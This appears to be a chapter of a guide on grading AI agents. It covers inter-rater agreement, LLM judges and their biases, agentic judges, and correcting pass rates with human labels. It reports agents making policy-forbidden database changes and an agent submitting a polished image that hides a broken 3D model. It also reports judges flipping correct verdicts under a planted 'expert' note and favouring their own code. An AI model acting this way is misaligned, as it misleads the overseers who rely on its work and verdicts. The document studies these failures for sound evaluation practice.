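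Human judgement also serves as a check on automated graders. If one model grades an agent and a second model grades the first, the two can agree with each other while diverging from what people think. For example, two judges that both prefer fluent answers to accurate ones will both favour a fluent wrong answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, therefore concludes that agreement among model judges is not enough to validate them.

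The main drawbacks of human grading are cost and delay. The step labels in OSWorld-Pro took more than 5,000 hours. At five minutes per transcript, one person would need about two working weeks to read 1,000 refund sessions. Law, finance and medicine need expert reviewers, and a company may have only a few. Anthropic also warns of reviewer fatigue, though it gives no figures.

Human grades can be inconsistent too. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people assessed chatbots' answers over several rounds. They confused the criteria, sometimes gave good scores alongside negative comments, and tended to trust answers with many sources, whether or not the sources were genuine or relevant. With practice, they became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate.

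### Agreement beyond chance

A team can check its reviewers by having two of them grade the same sessions independently. The share of matching verdicts is misleading if most sessions are good, however. Suppose two reviewers grade 100 refund sessions:

| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| First reviewer fails | 5 | 2 | 7 |
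| **Total** | 93 | 7 | 100 |

They agree on 90 sessions. But each reviewer passes 93% of sessions, so if they gave out verdicts at random at that rate, they would still agree on 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07, or 87%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87), or 0.23. This is low because, as the table shows, the reviewers agreed on only 2 of the 12 sessions that at least one of them failed.

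If the reviewers had instead passed 45 sessions together, failed 45 together and split on 10, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. So kappa depends on the mix of good and bad sessions as well as on the reviewers. A low kappa may only mean that the sample had too few failures to test the reviewers properly, so a team should report all four counts alongside kappa.

The formula also works for comparing a person with a model, and for more than two verdicts. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) asked models which of two chatbot answers was better, or whether they tied. The best set-up matched human preferences 71% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 36% agreement, so kappa was 0.55.

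### Criteria that change during grading

Reviewers can also disagree with their own earlier verdicts. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners evaluate a model that extracted names from 100 tweets. The practitioners marked outputs as good or bad while a tool called EvalGen suggested criteria and wrote checks for those criteria.

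Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those with mostly proper nouns. Another was unsure whether the model should extract "Nike" from the hashtag "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

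Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade, but they work out their criteria by grading. A rubric fixed in advance can therefore miss things the team later cares about. One participant who chose criteria first later said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) notes that several evaluation tools still prompt users for criteria up front.

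The study was small and the outputs were short. Agent transcripts are longer and give reviewers more to notice, so drift is probably at least as common there.

Drift isn't always an improvement. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule moved it towards what the model happened to produce. Similarly, a shop's reviewers might stop minding curtness after reading 50 curt transcripts. When a team changes a rule, it should write down the reason and regrade the earlier sessions so that the whole sample is graded by the same standard.

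### What automation offers

Automated verdicts are cheap. Soumik paid about a tenth of a cent per verdict for the best set-up and 1.5 cents for one that used a larger model. Those verdicts were on short answers, and long transcripts cost more to grade. OSWorld-Pro's judge cost 82 cents per session, but even at that price a team could grade 1,000 sessions for $820.

At these prices, a team may be able to grade every session, which matters most for rare faults that a small sample can miss. For example, if a few refunds go to the wrong customer, a coded check on every payment would catch them all, as long as someone had anticipated the fault and written the check.

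A team can also rerun the same graders after every change to the agent. Anthropic reports that Descript, which makes video-editing software, started with manual grading and moved to LLM judges. Descript's product team wrote the criteria, and people still check the judges periodically.

However, rerunning an LLM judge can change its verdicts. In one test in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 made the same set of comparisons three times, and all three verdicts matched in 76% of cases.

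### How coded checks and LLM judges work

Coded checks, such as the one that looks for a $72 refund in the shop's database, suit conditions that a program can test exactly. The practitioners in the EvalGen study generally preferred code for counts, formatting and required phrases, and liked being able to read and correct it.

Code applies a rule literally, which can be a problem if the rule is vague. All the participants in that study wanted outputs without hashtags. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, and another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both got a program that searched for the "#" character, which suited only the second participant.

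An LLM judge receives a prompt that contains the transcript, the criteria and instructions for giving a verdict. The verdict usually takes one of three forms:

- **Rubric:** the judge answers yes-or-no questions, such as "Did the agent state the amount before asking for approval?"
- **Single score:** it rates the whole session, for example from 1 to 5.
- **Pairwise comparison:** it reads two sessions on the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie.

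A single score is the easiest grading format to set up but the hardest to interpret. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) criticises such scores for merging different qualities without explaining the result. For example, a polite agent that gave a wrong answer and a rude one that gave the right answer could both get a 3. Pairwise comparison suits a choice between two versions of an agent, but it can't show whether either is good enough to release. A rubric shows which requirement the agent missed, so it is usually the best choice for finding faults.

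A rubric only helps if the judge follows it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of rubric items for medical chatbot answers, which should have made the judge reverse its verdicts. The judge did so in only 17% of cases with one set of answers and 32% with another. A small model wrote the reversed items, and some may have been imperfect despite a manual check, but that is unlikely to explain such low figures. Any team can run the same test on its own judge in an afternoon.

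Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each quality and letting each judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. For example, a judge can't tell whether a refund went through if the transcript doesn't include the payment tool's response, and it will guess if it has to choose yes or no. The team should send the unknowns to a person, because counting them as passes would also be guessing.

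### Biases and their remedies

LLM judges can also favour answers for reasons unrelated to quality. Soumik measured several of these biases with pairs of answers that deserved a tie. A positive figure in the table is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other. The formatted answers used markdown headings, bullet points and bold type.

| Judge | Preference for longer answer | Preference for formatted answer |
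|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The judges' strongest preference was for formatted answers, and people shared it less strongly. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. An evaluator can strip the formatting before the judge sees the answers. Asking the judge to reason step by step helped somewhat, reducing Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference from 0.76 to 0.60.

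The length bias varied between models, and none of the remedies reduced it in all of them. The test used older models and single answers, so a team should measure the bias in its own judge, for example by padding some of the agent's messages with filler and checking whether the scores rise.

Order bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first, was negligible in this test, at 0.04 or less. But *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that some judges that evaluate text and images together still change their preference when the order changes. The usual remedy is to run the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. When one answer is clearly better, this can lower accuracy by turning some correct verdicts into ties. On a set of such pairs, it reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62%.

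Judges also tend to favour their own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using tasks where a program could verify every rubric item. On coding problems, GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of items. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass it if the code was its own as if it came from an unrelated model. One possible reason is that a model that misunderstands a problem when writing the code misunderstands it again when marking. GPT-5's bias was the most extreme, and on a test of simple instructions the bias was statistically clear in only two of twelve judges.

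Hiding the author's name removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it, and that the bias was worst in pairwise comparisons. A team should therefore avoid using the same model to run its agent and to judge it, and should use code to check anything that code can verify.

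### Judges that gather their own evidence

An ordinary LLM judge sees only what the evaluator puts in the prompt. If the refund agent reports that it has paid the customer, the judge may have no way to check, whereas an agentic judge can look up the payment. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes agentic judging as a loop in which the judge runs a check, records what it finds, and uses that to choose the next check or reach a verdict.

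In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. They collected 516 sessions across 155 tasks in web research, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed each session to its final state so the judge could inspect the result. They measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of sessions passed by the judge that were really successful with the share of successful sessions that the judge passed.

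Access to tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, so switching to a better model can bring a similar gain. Tools can also lower scores, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fell from 69.8 to 62.7 on the file tasks.

The averages also don't show how lenient the judges were. Even with tools, DeepSeek passed 49% of the failed file sessions and 57% of the failed database sessions. Its F1 on the file tasks was 72.6, but a judge that passed every session would have scored about 62. A shop that wants to catch wrong refunds should first check what share of failed sessions the judge passes, then look at F1.

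DeepSeek misread tool output or reasoned badly from correct evidence more often than it chose the wrong tool, which it rarely did. In one task, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each behind. The judge found the remaining copies and recognised that the instructions could mean every copy, but it passed the session because it considered the agent's interpretation defensible.

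Tools help a judge most when the decisive evidence is outside the transcript. Agentic judges showed no consistent advantage over ordinary ones when You, Cai and colleagues compared them on benchmarks of paired answers, where the judge often has most of what it needs. Every extra check takes time and money. A judge with access to live systems could change something by accident or follow malicious instructions hidden in the data, so a team should give it read-only access, ideally to a copy. If the team already knows which record to look up, a coded check can do the job for less.

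### When a model also writes the evaluation

Some teams have also asked a model to choose the criteria and write the grading code. Zhou and colleagues at AWS tested this on 20 agents. They compared the coding agent Claude Code with EvalAgent, which adds evaluation instructions, templates and up-to-date software documentation to Claude Code. Each method was given one general and one specific evaluation request per agent, for a total of 40 evaluations per method. An evaluation counted as working only if it ran on the first try and produced meaningful results, so one that gave every session the same score failed.

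| Method, all with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Worked first time |
|---|---|
| One prompt, no tools | 17.5% |
| Claude Code, agent's source code only | 60% |
| Claude Code, with transcripts | 35% |
| Claude Code, with transcripts and a planning stage | 30% |
| EvalAgent | 65% |

The 60% figure is too high, because some of those evaluations used stand-in data instead of the agent's real behaviour. But nine of EvalAgent's 14 failures came from one software setting, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that fixing it would raise the success rate to 87.5%. Newer models would probably also do better.

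Evaluations that ran but measured the wrong thing are a more serious problem, because a team that saw only the final scores would have no reason to suspect them. With a planning stage but no guidance, Claude Code wrote an average of 12 metrics per agent, and unguided evaluations often favoured measures such as response time and token counts over success at the task. One plan called for experts to rate the output from 1 to 5, but the code searched for keywords instead. Another evaluation scored travel itineraries by looking for 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit.

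EvalAgent used keyword matching less often, and three experts preferred its evaluations to those from the planning version of Claude Code in 79.5% of comparisons. The study also tested whether the evaluations ran, but not whether they judged the agents' sessions correctly.

Models seem better at suggesting criteria than at turning them into reliable checks. In the EvalGen study, eight of the nine practitioners were pleased with how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted, although they usually deleted some and added one or two of their own. When asked whether the finished checks matched their own grades, they gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 7. A team that uses a model to write its evaluation should therefore edit the criteria, read the code, and confirm that the evaluation fails sessions with known faults, such as the one in which the agent refunded $80 instead of $72, before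 relying on it.

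## How closely automated verdicts match human ones

In published studies, automated graders agree with people about 58% to 96% of the time. The studies differ in what they asked the graders to judge, how much evidence the graders saw and how many of the sessions failed, so an agreement figure means little without those details.

### A judge that agrees with itself

A grader is *reliable* if it returns the same verdict when it grades the same session again, and *valid* if its verdict is right about what it is supposed to measure. A judge that passes every session is perfectly reliable, but its verdicts can't help the team distinguish good sessions from bad ones.

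Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested GPT-4.1 mini as a grader on 2,160 sessions from the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench. The model read each transcript twice, without seeing the policy or the correct result. Its two verdicts matched in 98.2% of sessions, but its overall verdict matched the reference state in only 56.2%.

The agents reached the reference state in 1,153 sessions, and the judge passed all but 17 of them. It also passed 929 of the 1,007 sessions that missed the reference state, so it passed 96% of all sessions. A judge that passed every session would have matched the reference state 53% of the time, and the kappa between this judge and the reference state is only about 0.07. Even the 98.2% rate at which the judge repeated its verdicts is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that passed sessions at random at the same rate would repeat its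 verdicts about 90% of the time. Running the judge more often and taking a majority vote wouldn't help, since it makes the same errors each time.

A reference state can be wrong too, so Im and a product manager at the same company independently labelled 120 of the sessions without seeing any grader's verdict. They agreed in 84% of sessions on whether the agent had handled the task correctly (kappa 0.69) and settled the rest by discussion. With the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 sessions, the reference state matched their labels 82% of the time. The judge matched them 58% of the time, compared with 57% for passing every session.

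In 11 of the labelled sessions, the agent changed the database when the policy required it to refuse. In a typical case, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy didn't allow them to cancel, the agent cancelled it, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed all 11. Im then tried stronger judges on full transcripts, with and without the policy:

| Grader | Agreement with people on the task | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct sessions failed (of 55) |
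|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Coded check for an unexpected change | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Reference state | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

Giving the weaker judges the policy made almost no difference. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change, but it also failed 40 of the 55 sessions that both people considered correct in every respect. Some of these failures may come from a difference in standards, because the annotators had agreed to call a session compliant if its final state complied with the policy, whereas a judge given the policy might fail a session for a skipped procedure. Whatever the reason, reviewers at a shop that used this judge would spend much of their time on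 good sessions.

The coded check tests only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. Its perfect score on the 11 sessions was almost guaranteed, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task expected none. The check missed 25 sessions in which a change was required but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. It would pass the session in which the refund agent paid $80 instead of $72.

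Eleven cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, one of the two annotators designed the study, and the agents were older models. But the lenient judge's errors are so one-sided that these limits don't change the main result, which is that its consistency didn't indicate how often it was wrong.

### Tests that accept too much or too little

Coded checks can also disagree with people. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents. The changes were attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, and 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

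Maintainers aren't fully consistent either. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests after the adjustment, and 35 points lower before it.

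The 68% figure is based on only 47 changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's error bars leave out. Across that range, the average gap would still be roughly 16 to 30 points.

The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, and others because of poor style or needless length. Software tests can catch a failed fix or broken code only in the cases they cover, and they rarely measure style.

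METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise after review, and better instructions might fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the old human-written changes. The study covers one benchmark and one harness, and its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. METR found weak signs that the gap was growing, but these largely disappeared when it included only models that were the best available when released.

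METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from 2025, found a similar result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two projects and passed the tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's own staff then read 15 of its changes and found none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the staff estimated that those four needed 26 more minutes of work on average. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, a fault that maintainers in the later study were told to ignore.

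Earlier research had found the opposite error. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts labelled more than 1,300 sessions by web-browsing agents. The coded checks rejected many sessions that the experts considered successful, so some agents looked worse than they were. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) found the same on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the desktop benchmark. Its two reviewers upheld every pass that the scripts had given Claude Sonnet 4.5, but independently found 37 and 35 sessions that the scripts had wrongly failed, with 34 sessions on both lists. The causes were ambiguous instructions and tasks that an agent could complete in several ways.

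These findings are compatible because a check that looks for one expected result will reject valid alternatives, while a set of software tests will accept any change that gets the tested cases right. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid change for only one task. A team that relies on coded checks should therefore have people read some passes and some failures, because it can't tell in advance whether its checks will wrongly accept work or wrongly reject it.

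### A judge calibrated on older agents

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) describes an attempt to replace human evaluators on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that gives agents real freelance projects, such as redesigning a ring or drawing a floor plan. An agent succeeds if the evaluators consider its work at least as good as a paid professional's.

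The center built an agentic judge that opens both pieces of work in the appropriate software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. It set the judge's pass mark so that four earlier models had about the same combined success rate as they had with human evaluators. It then applied the judge to two newer models:

| | Human evaluators | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
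| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Success is so rare on this benchmark that even a modest error rate can greatly distort the result. Even if the judge passed every GPT-5.5 project that people accepted, it must also have passed about 12% of the projects they rejected. For the earlier models, that rate can't have been much above 3%. The pass mark worked for the older agents' failures, but it let through more of the newer agents' failures because they were more convincing.

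For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, then submitted it. The 3D model it built was malformed, but a judge could discover this only by opening the project and inspecting the geometry. The center kept its human evaluators because this kind of judging requires skill with professional software, where current agents are weakest.

The judge did rank the models in nearly the same order as the human results, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The Center for AI Safety therefore considers it useful for tracking relative progress. A team could use such a judge to help choose between two versions of an agent, but not to decide whether either succeeds often enough to be released.

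### A note that changes the verdict

An agentic judge can find the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four such judges on about 980 sessions each from AJ-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Without any hints, the judges matched the benchmarks' verdicts on 70.5% to 76.3% of sessions. Those verdicts come from programs rather than people, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be faults in the benchmarks.

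The researchers then told the judge, in a one-sentence note added to its prompt, that a domain expert had already reviewed the session and was confident that the agent had succeeded or failed, whichever contradicted the judge's earlier verdict. Claude Opus 4.7 abandoned 38% of its correct verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned 11%. Without the note, Opus was the most accurate of the four judges, at 76.3%. When the researchers added only notes that gave the wrong verdict, its accuracy fell to 47.0%, the lowest of the four.

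In one session, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. Both with and without the note, the judge queried the database and confirmed that all 200 were there. With the note, it then marked the session as a failure and explained that it was deferring to the expert. This pattern accounted for 67% to 75% of the two Claude models' harmful changes of verdict. The models also changed their verdicts more often in the sessions they investigated for longer.

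The note was deliberately blunt. With a milder one, from someone who had "only skimmed" the session and thought the agent might not have finished, the judges still changed about one in ten correct verdicts. A real prompt could easily contain something similar, such as a reviewer's comment or a label from a cheaper judge.

In a separate test, telling Sonnet to ignore earlier opinions cut its harmful changes from 18% to 5%, but it also cut how often a correct note fixed a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. A team should generally keep earlier verdicts out of the prompt. If it suspects a fault, it should ask the judge to check for it rather than state that it occurred, since Brown and colleagues found that requests to check had a much smaller effect. The team should also hide human labels from the judge when measuring how well it agrees with people, because seeing them would inflate the measured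 agreement.

### Studies that find close agreement

*PAUSE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from testing judges on sessions by a personal assistant that handles health data and appointments. Each judge received a list of targets for the task and a summary of a successful session. Gemini 3 Pro matched the human verdict on 87% of easy sessions and 85% of hard ones. GPT-5 mini matched it on 80% and 77%, and tended to rely on the agent's transcript without comparing it with the summary.

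The paper doesn't report how many sessions were compared or who labelled them, and it doesn't correct the agreement rate for chance. The benchmark's usual judge passed three of the agents on 92% to 95% of the easy tasks. On those agents' sessions, a judge that passed every session would agree with people about as often as Gemini did.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger test, and its results are less favourable to automated grading. It presents OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, from nursing to engineering. Experts in each occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, spending more than an hour on each comparison on average. On a subset of 220 tasks, an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

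If guessing would produce about 50% agreement, a five-point gap means the grader's improvement over guessing is only about three quarters of an expert's. OpenAI recommends human comparison and doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for it.

*MKA* (November 2026), another benchmark of professional tasks, applied GDPval's method of measuring agreement to a newer agentic judge. The judge agreed with experts 96.2% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. Better models may explain some of the improvement, but the judgements were also much easier to make. GDPval's experts decided which piece of work was better overall, including its style and layout, while *MKA*'s experts checked one factual requirement at a time, such as whether a calculated value was correct.

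Agreement on single requirements also overstates agreement on whole sessions. If a judge is right on 96.2% of requirements and its errors are independent, it will get every requirement right in only 68% of sessions with ten requirements.

Studies of phone agents also report high agreement. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had nine graduate students label 931 sessions, with two to four students labelling each one. The best judge matched their final labels 90.9% of the time. For *iPrefBench* (2026), two people each labelled 50 sessions, and the judge agreed with them on 95.7% of individual requirements, with a kappa of 0.89.

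| Study | Human labellers | What they judged | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Im | the author and a colleague | whether the task was handled correctly | 58% to 74% | 84% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | experts in each occupation | which piece of work was better | 66% | 71% |
| Chen and colleagues | not stated | whether the agent met the task's targets | 77% to 87% | not reported |
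| Wang and colleagues | nine graduate students | whether the task succeeded | up to 90.9% | 88.4% |
| *iPrefBench* | two annotators, one per session | single requirements | 95.7% | not measured |
| *MKA* | domain experts | single factual requirements | 96.2% | 99.8% |

In the phone study, the best automated judge agrees more closely with the students' final labels than the students initially agreed with each other. This is because the students discussed their disagreements before settling on a label, which made the final labels more accurate than one student's first verdict.

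### Why the figures differ

The evidence given to the grader is part of the explanation. In the phone study, increasing the number of screenshots from one to 48 raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points. Shrinking the screenshots to fit in 192 of them then lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so how a team selects evidence matters as well as how much it includes.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a judge that writes the criteria before it sees the session, then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. It wrongly passed 1% to 8% of failed sessions, compared with at least 22% for one older judge and at least 45% for another. It also agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The older judges used older models, so the improvement can't be attributed to the design alone. *VeriCUA* (2026) instead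 lets the judge explore the software after the agent has finished. On the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, this cut the share of failed sessions that the judge wrongly passed from 15.4% to 7.7%, although the judge abstained on 18% of sessions.

Missing evidence can make a judge too strict as well. Im also tested a model that had to approve each database change before the agent could make it. In one session, it rejected a valid change to an order five times, mostly because nothing it had seen confirmed that the order was still pending. The software had given it only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status appeared at character 950.

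More evidence didn't correct Im's lenient judge, however. It passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes even with the full transcript, and all 11 when it also had the policy.

Agreement figures are also less informative when failures are rare. Without safeguards, Im's agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline sessions but only 0.8% of retail sessions. A judge that missed every forbidden change in retail could still judge 99.2% of retail sessions correctly. The phone study had almost equal numbers of successes and failures, so its judge could not have reached 90.9% by giving every session the same verdict. But if an agent failed only 5% of the time, most of the failures flagged by a judge that accurate would be false alarms.

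Judges also can't match people who disagree with each other. Im's two annotators agreed least about whether the agent had followed the policy. Even after meeting to align their criteria, they agreed on only 74% of sessions, with a kappa of 0.31. None of the main graders matched the annotators' final labels on this question more often than a rule that called every session compliant. Either the graders or the labels could have been poor, and we can't tell which from the data. A team in this position should clarify its policy before it tries to improve its judge.

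A judge's errors depend on which agent it grades and which model it runs on. The freelance judge became far more lenient when the agents improved. In the phone study, one judge model tended to fail good sessions and another tended to pass bad ones. If a team replaces the agent's model or the judge's, a change in the pass rate may come from the judge rather than the agent. The team can correct the pass rate for the judge's errors, but only with error rates measured on the current agent and judge.

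### Designing a decisive comparison

In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 sessions from five agents, using the same information as the automated judge but without seeing its verdicts. This tests whether the judge reaches the same verdicts as people given the same evidence, but it can't reveal faults that don't show up in that evidence. A better study would add a second group of experts who could also inspect the database and any files the agent produced. If the judge agreed with the first group but not the second, the team would know to give it more evidence before trying a stronger model.

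*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) separates an agent's real failures from errors in the coded check and from tasks that nobody could complete. Two groups of people labelled all 74 sessions on which two models disagreed. They also labelled 30 sessions on which the models agreed, which can reveal mistakes that both models made.

The sample also needs enough serious failures. Researchers would need about 100 forbidden changes to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share that a judge misses. At the rates in Im's study, finding that many would take roughly 500 random airline sessions or 12,000 retail ones. It would take less work to use coded checks to find suspicious sessions, label those and a random sample of the rest, and weight the results to reflect how common each kind is.

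The researchers would then keep the judge's prompt and pass mark unchanged and run the judge on agents released afterwards, with new human labels for each agent. For every agent, they would report the share of good sessions that the judge passes (its sensitivity) and the share of bad sessions that it fails (its specificity), with a separate figure for each serious kind of failure. If both rates held steady across several generations of agents, a team could label sessions occasionally and trust the judge in between. If the rates shifted as much as they did on the freelance projects, the team would need new human labels every time it changed its agent's model.

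## Combining a few human labels with many automated scores

A judge's error rates can change whenever the agent changes, so a team that uses a judge still needs people to keep labelling sessions. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed developers whose agents were in production or pilot use, and 31 of them said how they evaluated their systems. Of those 31, 74% used human checks, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used coded rules. Three quarters of the developers who used a judge also used human checks.

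With only 31 answers, the 74% has a margin of error of about 15 points, and many respondents came from the researchers' own networks. The survey closed in October 2025, so practice may have changed since. Some of the human checks are also part of the agent's normal operation, as when an engineer approves a proposed fix before it takes effect. But the researchers' interviews with 20 teams support the survey's finding, because every team that used a judge paired it with human review.

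### Sending uncertain verdicts to experts

Pan and colleagues describe a method in which the judge outputs a confidence level with each verdict. Experts review the low-confidence verdicts and a random sample of the rest. One team uses this method for an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals.

Without a random sample of the sessions the judge is confident about, a team would never see the judge's confident mistakes and couldn't calculate an overall success rate. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 refund sessions and is unsure about 200 of them. Experts review all 200 and find that 100 are good. They also review a random 80 of the other 800 and find that 72 are good. Pooling the reviews gives 172 good sessions out of 280, or 61%. But each of the 80 sampled sessions represents ten, so the right estimate is 100 + 720 = 820 good sessions out of 1,000, or 82%.

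Sending a judge's low-confidence cases to human reviewers saves effort only if the judge makes more mistakes on those cases. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Terra and 500 simulated three-sided dice. The model read a description of each die, predicted how 100 rolls would turn out and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Its confidence averaged 91 when the description contained no useful information, but only 15 when the description made the answer almost obvious, even though its predictions were then nearly perfect. Picking the low-confidence cases for review worked no better than picking at random.

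Predicting dice is an unusual task for a judge, and other judges' confidence may be a better guide to when they are wrong. A team can check this in its own reviews by comparing the judge's error rate on low-confidence verdicts with its error rate in the random sample. If the two rates are similar, the experts' time would be better used on a larger random sample.

### Two ways to correct a pass rate

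Suppose a team wants to know what share of its agent's sessions people would call good. Its judge passes a share s of the good sessions (its sensitivity) and fails a share c of the bad ones (its specificity), so its overall pass rate is:

judge's rate = s × true rate + (1 − c) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the *error-rate correction*:

true rate = (judge's rate + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

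*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The formula requires s + c to be above 1, because a judge whose s + c is exactly 1 passes good and bad sessions equally often.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, skips the two error rates and subtracts the judge's average error:

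true rate = judge's rate − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) on the calibration set

A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, so the average error is how far the judge overstates the pass rate on the human-labelled sessions.

Suppose the judge passes 66% of 2,000 refund sessions. People label a further 200 sessions, drawn at random from the same period, and the judge grades those too:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
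|---|---|---|---|
| Good, according to people | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Bad, according to people | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| **Total** | 132 | 68 | 200 |

The sensitivity is 108/120, or 0.9, and the specificity is 56/80, or 0.7. The error-rate correction gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 ÷ 0.6, or 60%. On the calibration set, the judge passed 66% and people passed 60%, so the judge overestimates the pass rate by 6 points on average. The prediction-powered estimate is therefore 66% minus 6 points, which is also 60%.

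The uncorrected pass rate also understates differences between agents. This judge would give a 66% pass rate to an agent that succeeds 60% of the time and an 84% pass rate to one that succeeds 90% of the time. It overrates agents with a true success rate below 75% and underrates those above it. A real improvement of 10 points raises the uncorrected rate by only 6.

### How much the judge adds

The 200 human labels alone give an estimate of 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200), or 3.46 percentage points. The judge is worth using only if it reduces that standard error.

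Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the prediction-powered estimate as the sum of two parts:

variance = variance of the judge's verdicts ÷ sessions with only a judge's verdict + variance of the judge's errors ÷ labelled sessions

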